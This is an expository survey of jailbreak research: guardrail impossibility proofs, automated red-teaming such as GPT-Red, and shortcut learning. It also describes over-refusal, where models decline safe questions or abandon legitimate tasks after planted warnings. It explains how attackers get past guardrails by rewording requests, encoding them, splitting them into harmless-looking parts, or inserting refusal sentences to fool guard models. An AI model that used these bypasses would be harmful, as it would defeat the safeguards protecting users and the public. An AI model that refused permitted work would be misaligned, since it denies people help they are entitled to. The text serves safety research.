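The right answer for a picture depends on what it shows, so researchers allow only small changes, which they assume will leave the content the same. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) states this assumption explicitly. For jailbreaks, Rando and colleagues argue that the prohibited output is wrong whatever the input was. If so, nobody needs to check that an altered prompt still means the same as the original, and limiting the size of the change would serve no purpose.

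Researchers can compare two image classifiers by attacking both with the same ε, the limit on how much an attack may change the image. A classifier that fails within that limit is insecure, but one that resists may still fail against a real attacker, who can make larger changes. For some classifiers, researchers can even prove that no change up to a given size will alter the label. Such a proof requires a way to measure the size of a change, and chatbots have no equivalent measure. Rando and colleagues see little hope of principled defences for chatbots and describe the existing ones as ad hoc. These include training on attacks that have already succeeded and adding external filters.

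Instead of only changing the prompt, an attacker with a copy of a model can train it further until it stops refusing. Researchers never counted retraining as an attack on image classifiers, because anyone can retrain a classifier to be inaccurate. Retraining a chatbot does count, because the attacker wants the information it was refusing to give and doesn't mind if it becomes worse at other tasks.

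Success is also harder to define for a jailbreak. It is easy to check whether a classifier's label has changed, but developers' policies use vague phrases like "harm others", and a non-expert may not be able to tell whether dangerous instructions would work. If a user pastes in a harmful text and asks the chatbot to repeat it, the output may break the policy, and the formal definition given earlier would count this as a jailbreak even though the user has learned nothing.

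OpenAI's researchers faced this problem when building GPT-Red, a language model trained to attack other models. Its jailbreak training gave no credit for prompts that already contained the prohibited content and only asked for a superficial change, such as a translation, or for prompts that didn't look like plausible conversations (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*). These rules limit the attacker, as ε does for pictures, but the researchers had to choose them by judgement. Another team could reasonably choose different rules, and its success rates would then measure something different.

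Rando and colleagues discuss the opposite conclusion, that jailbreaks are easier to prevent because the forbidden outputs are the same whatever the input. The argument is that an image classifier must recognise guacamole and never mistake a cat for it, while a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs, such as instructions for building explosives. They reply that the same knowledge can come out in many forms, including answers to harmless-looking questions, so it is hard to define what counts as revealing it or to test that a chatbot never does.

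Over-refusal is another difficulty. A chatbot that refuses every request never produces a prohibited output, but nobody would want to use it. A useful chatbot must tell harmful requests from harmless ones, so the right reply again depends on the prompt. The customer with a nut allergy, for example, may deserve an answer that a rival cook should not get. Where context can change the right answer, a tester must check whether an altered prompt still deserves a refusal, just as image researchers must check whether an altered picture still shows a cat. The argument from input-independence is therefore strongest for outputs that a developer would withhold from everyone.

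Researchers can also set an artificial bound on attacks where no natural one exists. Rando and colleagues point out that attacks could be limited to a prefix of fixed length or to small changes in a sentence. They recommend such well-defined problems for scientific work, even though real attackers would ignore the limits. The suffix experiments already come close to this kind of problem.

### Human attackers and automated search

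If jailbreaks differ from adversarial examples in these ways, the best methods for finding them may differ too. Nasr and colleagues point out that image attacks were unusual in computer security. People find most new attacks on computer systems through ingenuity, with help from software. For images, algorithms that follow the gradient and need little computation did far better than any person could. Researchers built similar algorithms to attack chatbots, but these were slow and unreliable. One well-known search queries the model 512 times at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 times in all, to produce a 20-token suffix.

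Rando and colleagues say that people still find worse failures in chatbots than automated methods do, citing *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, August 2024). That study used 240 harmful requests to test several defences built on a small open model, Llama 3 8B. Experienced testers had up to 30 minutes each to get a request answered, and up to three could try the same request. The researchers also ran six automated attacks and counted a request as answered if any of them succeeded. On the three defences that allowed a direct comparison, the human success rate was still 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher.

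The human testers had an important advantage in this comparison because they could hold a conversation, while the automated attacks had only one turn. About 92% of the humans' successful attacks took more than one turn. Li and colleagues therefore advise caution, since some of the gap may reflect the longer conversations rather than human skill.

More recent evidence is mixed. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported on a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the participants collectively succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. But a scenario counted as a human success if any participant succeeded, which raises the human rate.

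In July 2026, Wallace and colleagues reported the opposite result for GPT-Red. They took scenarios from a 2025 competition and had GPT-Red write new attacks to replace the human ones. Against GPT-5.1, it succeeded in substantially more scenarios than people had. They warn that this doesn't make it better than people in general, since people may think of kinds of attack that it wouldn't produce. The scenarios also tested prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. Success at prompt injection is often easy to check, for example by seeing whether the model sent a private file. A general claim that people are better attackers now looks out of date, but the result doesn't show whether people or automated attackers are better at jailbreaks.

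GPT-Red also works differently from the suffix searches. It can try a message on the target, read the response and revise its wording, much as a human tester would. In one trial it posed as a trusted administrator and persuaded an AI agent that ran an office vending machine to cut a price to $0.50. Because anyone could understand this lie, its success is easier to explain as a gap in what the agent had learned about whom to trust than as a quirk in how it reacts to particular strings.

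Researchers haven't split into two camps over this, because one can hold that the underlying weakness is the same and still think that the methods developed for pictures are a poor guide. Carlini and Tramèr also co-wrote the paper by Nasr and colleagues, which calls jailbreaks and prompt injections "instances of the exact same adversarial machine learning problems" that researchers had studied for a decade. It also concludes that testing defences for language models has more in common with computer security than with earlier work on adversarial examples.

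### Pfau's division

AI researcher Jacob Pfau thinks the usual labels are part of the problem. He divides attacks by what they exploit in a short online comment, *A frame for thinking about adversarial attacks vs jailbreaks*.

He uses the term "cognition attacks" for attacks that exploit a model's internal circuitry, the parts of the network that carry out particular operations. The circuitry is useful in general, but a model accepts so many different inputs that an attacker can find some that combine these parts in harmful ways. His examples include suffixes found automatically and requests written in a computer encoding.

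Generalization attacks exploit what training left unspecified. Suppose a customer tells the restaurant's chatbot that a kidnapper will hurt them unless they hand over the sauce recipe. The owner never thought of this case, so the training examples contain nothing like it. Let f be the rule "never reveal the recipe" and g the rule "never reveal it unless someone is in danger". For every prompt x in the training data,

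f(x) = g(x),

but the two rules disagree about the kidnapping. Training on that data can't determine which rule the chatbot learns. A chatbot that answers may be applying g perfectly well, with nothing wrong in its circuitry.

Pfau says that neither "adversarial attack" nor "jailbreak" matches either of his categories. How an attacker found an input also doesn't show which category it belongs to. Someone with full access to a model's internals might find a case that training left open, and someone who can only send prompts might stumble on a fault in the circuitry.

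He makes two predictions about defences:

| Kind of attack | Rewording or filtering the prompt | More training data |
|---|---|---|
| Cognition | Should help against many attacks | Effect unclear |
| Generalization | Should not help | Should bring steady improvement |

Rewording means another program restates the prompt before the model sees it. This removes the exact string that a suffix attack depends on but leaves the kidnapper in the prompt. More training data should help with the kidnapper prompt, because examples of people under threat would show the model which rule its owner wants it to follow. Extra examples of ordinary conversation might never resemble the unusual inputs that a suffix attacker looks for.

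The prediction about filters fits a filter that flags strange text better than one that checks what the person would obtain. A filter that blocks any request for the recipe would also stop the customer with the kidnapping story, unless its developers had also not addressed that case or had trained it to let emergencies through.

Pfau's division also conflicts with the one in *Jailbroken*. Pfau counts encoded requests as cognition attacks, whereas *Jailbroken* treats them as a standard case of mismatched generalization, since the model learned to read the code but not to refuse requests written in it. If *Jailbroken* is right, a developer could close the gap by adding encoded requests to the safety training, although an attacker might then switch to another code. Decoding the prompt and restating it in plain English should work on either account, because it removes the strange input and returns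 the request to the kind of text that safety training covered. The success of this defence would therefore not show which account is correct.

For the same reason, anyone who tests Pfau's predictions has to assign each attack to a category before trying the defences. If a researcher calls an attack a cognition attack only because rewording stopped it, the prediction can never fail.

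## The view that any guardrail must have a bypass

*Jailbroken* and Pfau's comment both sort attacks by what makes them work. A third view groups jailbreaks and adversarial inputs together despite those differences, because the same limits on guardrails make both possible. If no guardrail can stop every harmful prompt, some bypass always exists, whether it is a meaningless suffix, a story or a misspelling.

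The claim is false if taken literally, because a chatbot that refuses every request has no bypass, and neither does one that can only choose among twenty replies its owner has approved. The version worth taking seriously is about guardrails that leave a chatbot useful. Several researchers have offered proofs of this version, but whether it holds for real systems depends on the assumptions in the proofs.

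### Vassilev's argument from incompleteness

The broadest proof comes from Apostol Vassilev, lead author of NIST's taxonomy. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that a finite set of mathematical rules always leaves some true statements unproved. Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), which the journal IEEE Security & Privacy published in May 2026, treats guardrails as such a set of rules. NIST's announcement, *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems*, concludes that there will always be a prompt that makes an AI system disregard its rules.

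The proof uses a later version of Gödel's theorem, by Gregory Chaitin, about the shortest program that prints a given text. A very short program can print "ab" a million times, but for a random text of the same length the shortest program is about as long as the text. Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. The theorem concerns statements of the form

K(x) > n.

Suppose a checker could prove such a statement for n = 1,000,000. Someone could then write a program that goes through texts and proofs in order until it finds a proof that K(x) > 1,000,000 for some x, and prints that x. If the fixed part of the program takes 5,000 bits, the whole program takes about 5,020, because writing down n needs only log₂ n ≈ 20 more. So a program of about 5,020 bits would print a text that no program of a million bits or fewer can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker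 cannot prove the statement for any text, even though it is true of infinitely many.

Vassilev's conclusion doesn't follow from this. The unprovable statement is about the length of programs and has nothing to do with harm. He also takes his texts from the set of prompts that the policy already blocks. The theorem therefore shows that the checker can't prove a mathematical fact about some blocked prompts, not that any prompt gets through. If the restaurant blocks every prompt containing the word "sauce", there are infinitely many such prompts whose K(x) it can't establish, but it still blocks them all.

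Even if the unprovable statement were "this prompt is harmful", Gödel's theorem wouldn't guarantee a bypass. A formal theory can leave a statement undecided, but a guardrail has to pass or block every prompt. A bypass follows only if the guardrail passes whatever it can't prove harmful. A guardrail that blocked whatever it couldn't prove safe would instead block more harmless prompts. Learned guard models score prompts without proving anything about them, so Gödel's theorem doesn't explain their mistakes.

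Vassilev has a second theorem for real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. In its proof, the search program has to include the checker. If the checker is a guard model with 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) stored at 16 bits each, the program is at least 192 billion bits long, and the contradiction requires n to be at least that large. But a prompt of a million tokens, at four characters per token and 8 bits per character, has only 32 million bits, and a program can print it by containing it. K(x) > n is therefore false for every prompt the system accepts. So the proof doesn't cover this checker, though it might work for a much smaller one.

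Vassilev also argues informally that language is endlessly ambiguous, so a finite set of rules can't anticipate every way of hiding an intention. A question about how people break bank encryption could come from a historian, a cryptography student or a thief. This argument is a better reason than the theorem to expect bypasses, but it doesn't prove that every useful guardrail has one.

### Policies that no program can enforce

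For some policies, the theory of computation rules out a perfect guardrail. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers a model that could output any text. A perfect guard for this model exists if and only if the set of forbidden outputs is decidable, meaning that some program can always determine whether a given text belongs to the set. The set of replies containing the word "vinegar" is decidable, so a perfect guard could enforce a ban on them. If the set of forbidden outputs is undecidable, no guard can be perfect, even one that is itself a language model.

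*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of an undecidable policy, a ban on chatbots writing harmful programs. A program might run a long calculation and email out the sauce recipe only if the calculation ends. To judge this program, a filter would have to determine whether the calculation ends, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. Rice's theorem extends his result to every non-trivial question about what a program computes. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies Rice's theorem, among others, to the broader question of whether anyone can verify that a whole AI system is safe.

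Glukhov and colleagues concede that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because they have limited memory and handle texts of limited length. They point to virus detection as evidence that the problem is still hard in practice, especially when a program's writer is trying to hide what it does.

A guardrail can sometimes avoid the problem by monitoring what a program does instead of predicting it. According to *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, a monitor can exactly enforce a ban on a named set of harmful actions if it sees every action a running program takes and can stop each one. The restaurant may not be able to predict whether the program will email the recipe, but it can block the email when the program tries to send it. This works less well for a chatbot that only talks, because the harm lies in what its words mean.

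### Codes and harmless parts

Glukhov and colleagues have a second proof, which does cover texts of limited length. They assume the model can apply any reversible code a user describes, and the filter has no information about which codes the user can read. If a text is forbidden, its coded version must be forbidden too, since the user can decode it.

Some code turns the sauce recipe into a harmless reply, such as "The patio opens at six." The filter can't rule out that the customer and the chatbot are using that code, so it has to block the sentence. The same reasoning applies to every other reply, so the filter must block either every reply or none.

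This result depends on requiring the filter to block anything that could conceivably carry a forbidden message. A customer can't design a code that turns the recipe into a remark about the patio without already knowing the recipe. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker would need a code that works without knowing the forbidden message in advance, and that models make mistakes when they apply complicated transformations. Ordinary codes also tend to produce what looks like gibberish, which a filter could block. The proof covers only filters that check the output. A filter that also checks the prompt may detect the instructions for the code, although working out what complicated instructions will do can require running them.

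Their third argument, which needs no code, is about what they call mosaic prompts. These collect a forbidden answer in harmless parts, like the customer's separate questions about vinegar and garlic. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat the problem as one of computer security, with access controls and user monitoring, rather than expect better classifiers to solve it.

### Behaviour that training leaves in the model

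Safety training works inside the model, so a limit on what filters can do doesn't automatically apply to it. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) argues that if training makes a bad behaviour rare without removing it, some prompt can still trigger it.

They treat the model's output as a mixture of two sources of text,

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

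where P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well and α is the share of P₋ before anyone enters a prompt. Suppose the restaurant's chatbot is a mixture of a discreet waiter and an indiscreet one, and the indiscreet one appears once in a million conversations, so α = 0.000001. The model continues a text in whatever way best fits what came before, so a prompt s works as evidence about which waiter is speaking. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it is the indiscreet one become

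[α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(s) / P₊(s)].

If each sentence in the prompt is ten times as likely to come from the indiscreet waiter, six sentences make the odds even and eight make them 100 to 1. If α were a million times smaller, at one in a trillion, the attacker would need 14 sentences to reach 100 to 1, only six more.

In the general theorem, a prompt of length

(1/β)(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

is enough. Here β is the least evidence that each sentence gives on average, and ε is how far the model's behaviour may still be from that of the bad source. Some common protections raise the required length without removing the bypass. If the developer puts instructions to behave well before every conversation, the attacker's prompt has to grow in proportion to them. If the system writes n replies and picks the best-behaved one, the attacker needs only (log n)/β more sentences. In a conversation, the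 model's own refusals count as evidence for the discreet waiter, so the attacker has to write more to outweigh them.

The theorem also suggests why role-play and other readable prompts can work. A prompt that resembles the bad source's text makes the model more likely to continue with text from that source, while random characters might fit neither source.

The theorem assumes that the bad source keeps behaving badly whatever the prompt, and that it remains distinguishable from the good one however long the text gets. A language model usually gives even a very bad reply some tiny probability, but that alone doesn't satisfy these assumptions. If training removed the bad source entirely, α would be 0 and the theorem would not apply.

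Nobody knows how to divide a real model into such sources, so Wolf and colleagues used a substitute. They trained a copy of a small open model, Llama 2 13B, to be disagreeable and prompted the original with the copy's text. The original became disagreeable too after about three sentences, close to what the theory predicted. They also tested hostility to immigration. Both traits are attitudes, so the experiment is weak evidence about requests for dangerous instructions.

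They also found that β was about five times as large after safety training as before. Suppose training also cuts α from one in a hundred to one in a hundred million, which makes log(1/α) four times as large. The main term in the formula then falls by a fifth, so the bad behaviour would be much rarer in ordinary use but slightly easier to bring out on purpose. Wolf and colleagues leave this as a conjecture. They note that a limit on prompt length could in theory serve as a guardrail, but if three sentences are enough to bring out the behaviour, the limit would be too short for most users.

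### When the filter is weaker than the model

A guard model, or filter, checks every prompt, so companies keep it smaller than the model it protects to avoid delay and expense. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study what follows when the filter is less capable than the model. They point out that if the two were equally capable, the developer could use the filter in the model's place but would still have to make the filter safe. A later version of the paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), compares Llama Guard 4, a guard model with about 12 billion parameters, with models like GPT-5 and Gemini, which are significantly larger.

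Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which cryptographers invented in the 1990s to send messages that nobody can read until some time has passed. Take the number 2 and square it ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 77. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can skip the ten steps, because

2^(2¹⁰) and 2⁴ leave the same remainder, 16.

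In a real puzzle, the divisor is too large for anyone but its maker to factor. The maker can find the answer quickly, while everyone else has to do all the steps in order, so extra computers don't help.

Suppose a prompt hides a harmful request in a puzzle that takes a million steps to solve. A model with time for a million steps can read the request, but a filter with time for only 10,000 can't. In the proof, the prompt also looks like an ordinary one, so the filter can't detect the puzzle. The filter must either let the prompt through or block harmless prompts at almost the same rate.

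The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. It also assumes that the filter runs significantly faster than the model and accepts a wide variety of harmless prompts, so the proof does not cover a filter that refuses everything.

The main limitation is that Ball and colleagues construct a special model that looks for such puzzles and follows the instructions inside. They prove that there are models that no fast prompt filter can protect, and admit that this one may seem contrived. In the 2026 version they reply that an outside body can't see inside the models it has to filter, so its filter must work for all of them. This is a good reply for a regulator that wants to put one filter in front of many companies' models, but it matters less to a developer that can examine its own model and design a filter for it.

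A request in Welsh would also get past a filter that reads only English, so the gap doesn't depend on unusual puzzles. In small tests, Ball and colleagues found that in nine of ten comparisons, two existing guard models missed harmful prompts more often when the prompts took extra work to decode. The developer could make the filter more capable, but every user would then pay more and wait longer.

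A second theorem covers output filters, even those with more computing time than the model. It applies only where harm is hard to recognise from the output, as in a business plan that saves money by subtly excluding certain customers. It doesn't apply when the restaurant compares a plain reply with its recipe.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe and that government auditors should have access to its internals. Their theorems leave open whether safety training, or a filter that uses the model's internal activity, could do better.

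### The cost of finding a bypass

The main objection to this view is that a bypass may exist but take too long to find. Every combination lock has a combination that opens it, but knowing this doesn't tell a thief how long the search will take. At a thousand tries a second, a thief can try every combination of a four-digit lock in ten seconds, but a 40-digit lock would take far longer than the age of the universe.

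*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* notes that its theorems set no minimum above zero for a guardrail's average error. An imperfect guardrail could fail on one prompt in a trillion and be accurate enough for ordinary use. Carlini and colleagues' worst-case argument is a reason not to rely on that average, since an attacker needs only one failure. But the attacker still has to find it, and the prompt length in Wolf and colleagues' theorem only partly indicates how hard that is, because a short prompt can take a long search to find.

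Chatbot guardrails have so far been much easier to get past than a 40-digit lock. A thief who tries a wrong combination learns only that it was wrong, while an attacker can use a chatbot's partial answer to work out what to change. NIST quotes Vassilev as saying that finding and using unknown flaws in traditional software has often taken the resources of a state, whereas attackers can use language to hide what they want in countless ways.

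Vassilev accepts that a bypass can exist and still be hard to find. His proof doesn't show how to find one, and he thinks developers should aim to make the search take more resources than attackers have. He recommends that they constantly look for new attacks, update the guardrails against each one they find, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

If one in 100,000 of an attacker's prompts gets the sauce recipe and each prompt costs one cent, finding a bypass costs $1,000 on average. A rival who values the recipe at $500 then has no reason to try. The search takes longer if the developer finds and fixes the easiest bypasses first. Quick updates shorten the time a bypass is useful, and limiting the damage it can do makes it worth less to the attacker.

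The strategy could fail if one bypass works on many systems. By the same calculation, a bypass that works on ten restaurants' chatbots may be worth $5,000, which would make the search profitable again. Vassilev warns that attackers who find a weakness in one company's system soon use it against others with the same weakness. Automated attackers such as GPT-Red could also make each try cheaper or reduce the number needed, and someone who wants to cause harm may be willing to lose money on the attack. Neither the proof nor NIST's announcement estimates what a bypass costs today, so they don't show how far developers are from Vassilev's goal.

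Developers who follow this strategy need some way to tell whether their model is getting harder to break. Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, a paper from the computational linguistics conference EACL, propose a measure called Safety-Net. It compares a model optimised purely for harmful replies with one that starts from the safety-trained model and is then pushed towards harm. For a prompt x, the measure is

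Δ(x) = E[R_unsafe for the first model] − E[R_unsafe for the second],

where E is the average over replies and R_unsafe is a score that rises with harmfulness. If the first model scores 10 and the second scores 9, the gap is 1 and safety training has held back very little. If the second scores only 2, the gap is 8.

Nobody can calculate this gap directly for a real chatbot. Beetham and colleagues prove that it is no larger than

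max(R_unsafe − R_safe) − min(R_unsafe − R_safe),

where R_safe is the score that safety training rewards, and the maximum and minimum are over all possible replies. The further apart the safe and unsafe objectives are, the larger this limit becomes. But it is only an upper limit. If it is 1, the model has little protection, while if it is 12, the gap could be 8 or it could be 0.

Beetham and colleagues estimated the limit for several small open models from ten altered versions of each harmful request, using how likely the model was to begin its reply with "Sure" as a stand-in for the scores. Models with higher estimates tended to resist attacks better. Llama2-7B did well on both measures and Falcon-7B did badly, but Pythia-7B had a fairly high estimate and was still among the easiest to break. Beetham and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. They compared the estimates only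 with automated attacks that add a suffix, so the measure may not predict how hard it would be for a person to get past the same model with a story or a long conversation.

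## Do guardrails respond to words or to harm?

An attacker who knows that a bypass exists still has to find it. With the restaurant's word filter, the obvious place to look is the wording, because the filter only adds up points for words. It blocks the harmless pancake question for the same reason. If safety training and guard models also depend on particular words, that one fault would explain both why keyword changes get past them and why they over-refuse. If they respond instead to what the person would obtain, a keyword change should usually fail, and over-refusal needs another explanation.

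### Shortcut learning

A model learns a shortcut when it relies on a feature that happened to accompany the right answer in its training data, instead of the one its developer intended. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) traces shortcuts to biases in datasets. Once a model has learned a feature that predicts the label, it may rely on that feature alone, even if the feature is only an accident of how people collected the data.

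Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, apply the idea to prompts. They describe a prompt x as carrying two signals,

φ(x) = φ_sem(x) + φ_surf(x),

where φ_sem is the meaning of the request and φ_surf is the pattern of words on its surface. In the question about the secret recipe, φ_sem is the wish to have the recipe and φ_surf includes the word "secret". Kim and Kim offer this as a way to think about prompts and don't claim that a real network keeps the two signals apart.

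The restaurant can use four kinds of question to find out which signal its chatbot follows:

| Question | Harmful goal | Alarming word | If the chatbot follows words | If it follows harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the secret recipe for the house sauce? | Yes | Yes | Refuses | Refuses |
| What goes into the house sauce? | Yes | No | Answers | Refuses |
| What is the secret of a good pancake recipe? | No | Yes | Refuses | Answers |
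| When do you open? | No | No | Answers | Answers |

The two chatbots respond in the same way to the request for the secret recipe and to the question about opening hours. If the owner trains the chatbot only on questions like these, both rules fit the data perfectly and nothing in the training favours the right one. In Pfau's kidnapping example, two rules also agreed on every training prompt.

Shortcuts could also connect the view that jailbreaks are adversarial examples with the view that they are gaps in safety training. According to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, adversarial examples are at least partly a consequence of shortcut learning. A gap in safety training leaves out the examples that would have ruled out a shortcut, and an attacker writes an adversarial input to exploit it.

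When a developer changes a filter's threshold, missed attacks normally fall as false alarms rise, or the reverse. Both can rise if a model learns a shortcut, such as associating certain words with attacks. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) describes this in AI agents that developers had trained to resist attacks. The agents learned which words tended to appear in attacks, then detected a smaller share of real attacks than before the training and raised far more false alarms.

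Ordinary words can trigger a refusal. For *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), researchers removed the openly harmful words from harmful training examples, leaving only ordinary phrasing. A model's internal activations for a harmless question tended to be closer to its activations for this leftover phrasing when it refused the question than when it answered. For instance, if most of the restaurant's forbidden examples began with "Give me a full list of", the chatbot might refuse to list the desserts.

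### Harmless requests in alarming words

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test for over-refusal. It contains 250 safe questions, such as how to kill time at an airport, that resemble unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe questions that differ from the safe ones by as few words as possible. With its developers' original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% and partly refused 2%.

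Röttger and colleagues attributed these refusals to lexical overfitting, meaning that the models were too sensitive to certain words or phrases. The models date from 2023, so the rates are weak evidence about current chatbots, but researchers still use the questions.

Word matching alone doesn't explain some of the answers. Llama 2 answered a question about killing time by declining to suggest anything harmful and then listing safe ways to pass the time, so it had interpreted the question correctly. Most of GPT-4's full refusals concerned private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number. Those questions contain no violent language, and GPT-4 seems to have applied a privacy rule even though the characters aren't real.

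GPT-4 also refused all but one of the unsafe questions. A filter that looked only for the word "kill" couldn't have distinguished killing a person from killing a Python process, which means stopping a program. Over-refusal can come from the system prompt as well as from training. When Röttger and colleagues removed Llama 2's system prompt without changing the model, full refusals fell from 38% to 14%.

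Kim and Kim investigated how training could produce this sensitivity. Most of the refusals in safety-training data consist of a stock statement that the model can't help, followed by a reason. They trained four small open models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, and varied only the form of the refusals. The results for two of the models were:

| Model and training refusals | Safe XSTest questions answered | Harmful AdvBench requests answered | Average success of jailbreak tests |
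|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, statement and reason | 39% | 2% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reason only | 71% | 2% | 20% |
| Mistral 7B, statement and reason | 49% | 1% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B, reason only | 75% | 4% | 15% |

AdvBench is a widely used set of harmful requests. On another such set, the models trained only on reasons answered 6% of the requests, up from 2% for Llama and none for Mistral, so the change made them slightly less safe.

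A stock statement is the same for every request, so a model can learn to produce it in response to anything harmful requests have in common, including alarming words. But a reason has to fit the particular request. Reasons that named the requested action worked better than general ones, and raised the share of safe questions that Llama answered from 66% to 80%.

These results also make it unlikely that one fault causes both most over-refusal and most jailbreaks. If one did, training that made models less dependent on surface patterns should have reduced both. Over-refusal fell sharply, but the average success rate of the jailbreaks tested fell by only one percentage point. That average covers many kinds of attack, so it could hide a larger improvement against keyword changes.

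### Harmful requests without alarming words

The strongest evidence that refusals depend on words comes from Golchin and Wetter's *Intent Laundering* (2026). They examined two similar sets of requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, and found many openly incriminating phrases that a real criminal would be unlikely to type. By one measure of similarity, only about 11% of AdvBench's 520 requests were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of maths problems.

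They removed near-duplicates and had GPT-5.1 rewrite the remaining requests without the alarming language, while trying to keep the intent. They then sent both versions to ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 7B, and used GPT-5.1 to judge the responses. To check whether the effect extended beyond AdvBench and HarmBench, they also tested the requests published with the StrongREJECT scoring guide, using Sonnet 4 instead of Claude Sonnet 3.7.

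| Set of requests | Number used | Average success, original wording | Average success, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.55% | 79.10% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.54% | 88.06% |

Even the most resistant models answered 70.5% of the rewritten HarmBench requests. Golchin and Wetter conclude that the models' refusals depend largely on alarming language and that tests with these datasets make models look safer than they are.

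The conclusion holds only if the rewritten requests would obtain the same harmful help. To check this, the judge was given the original intent and told to rate a response as safer if it no longer served that intent. A rewritten request counted as a success only if the response was also usable in practice. The judge's safety ratings matched the majority view of three human experts on 90% of a sample of 100 responses. Even if the other 10% were all false successes, the AdvBench figure would fall only to about 78%, so errors at this rate can't explain the increase.

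However, GPT-5.1 both rewrote the requests and judged the results. If it wrongly classed a new version as keeping the original intent, it might repeat the mistake as judge. The experts also agreed with each other on safety only 82% of the time, which shows how hard it is to tell whether a response would help someone cause harm.

A more serious problem is that Golchin and Wetter compare the original requests with versions that change both the words and the framing, so their figures can't show how much of the increase came from the words. If someone replaces "secret recipe" and also presents the question as part of a story, and the chatbot then answers, they can't tell which change caused it to answer.

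*When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, 2026) compared how AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, responded to different wordings of the same risk, a legal hold on documents needed for a lawsuit. One version contained an explicit warning, and the other gave the same facts without warning language. The agents should have held back in both cases. DeepSeek V4 Pro held back in 100% of cases with the warning and in none with the plain facts. GPT-5.4 held back in 95% of cases with the warning and 48% without it, and Gemini 3 Flash in 43% and 14%.

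The experiment used only seven pairs of tasks. If wording made no difference and the two tasks in every pair still had different results, the chance that all seven differences would go in the same direction is 2 × (1/2)⁷ = 1.6%. The DeepSeek result is therefore unlikely to be luck, but the differences for the other two models could be. In a second setting, where the agents published documents, DeepSeek showed no difference and Gemini's was in the opposite direction. Warning language can strongly affect a recent model, but it doesn't do so reliably.

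Besides changing keywords to disguise a harmful request, an attacker can exploit this sensitivity to stop an agent from doing legitimate work, by making a harmless task look harmful. Xiao planted false warnings in the material for 51 tasks. The warnings made Gemini 3 Flash fail 9.8% of the tasks after it had completed the versions without a warning. The failure rate rose to 86.3% when its instructions also told it to put caution first. Such a warning is an adversarial input but not a jailbreak, because the agent gives no prohibited output.

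### Guard models that trust a refusal

Guard models that check replies can also learn a shortcut, which is to treat refusals as harmless. Developers often collect harmless replies to harmful prompts from safety-trained models, which tend to refuse, and harmful replies from models without safety training. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined one resulting dataset, WildGuardMix. It contained 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labelled "unharmful". In another dataset, only 114 of 19,750 refusals were labelled "harmful".

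A guard model could learn from such data that any reply containing a refusal is safe. But a chatbot can say it won't reveal the sauce recipe and then reveal it in the next sentence.

Feng and colleagues took harmful replies and inserted a stock sentence of refusal, leaving everything else unchanged. They tried three such sentences and counted a failure if at least one changed the guard model's verdict from harmful to unharmful. With the sentence at the start of 282 harmful replies, the failure rates for nine guard models from six families were:

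| Guard model | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 37.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 18.1% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 16.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 8.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 6.0% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 5.6% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 4.9% |

The highest rate in any test was 59.4%, for WildGuard when the sentence was added to the end of replies from another dataset. These figures leave out replies that a guard model had already missed. WildGuard caught 67.4% of the 282 replies in their original form, but only 29.7% (67.4 − 37.7) in every version.

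To check that the effect came from the refusal, Feng and colleagues also inserted sentences that refused nothing, such as a fact about geography. These changed WildGuard's verdict for only 0.7% of the harmful replies. For the two Nemotron models, the same sentences had almost as much effect as the refusals, so those models show little sign of the shortcut. The Nemotron training data included 5,200 extra safe replies that did more than refuse, for example by explaining the danger or suggesting an alternative. This supports the idea that the shortcut comes from the training data, although the guard models also differ in other ways.

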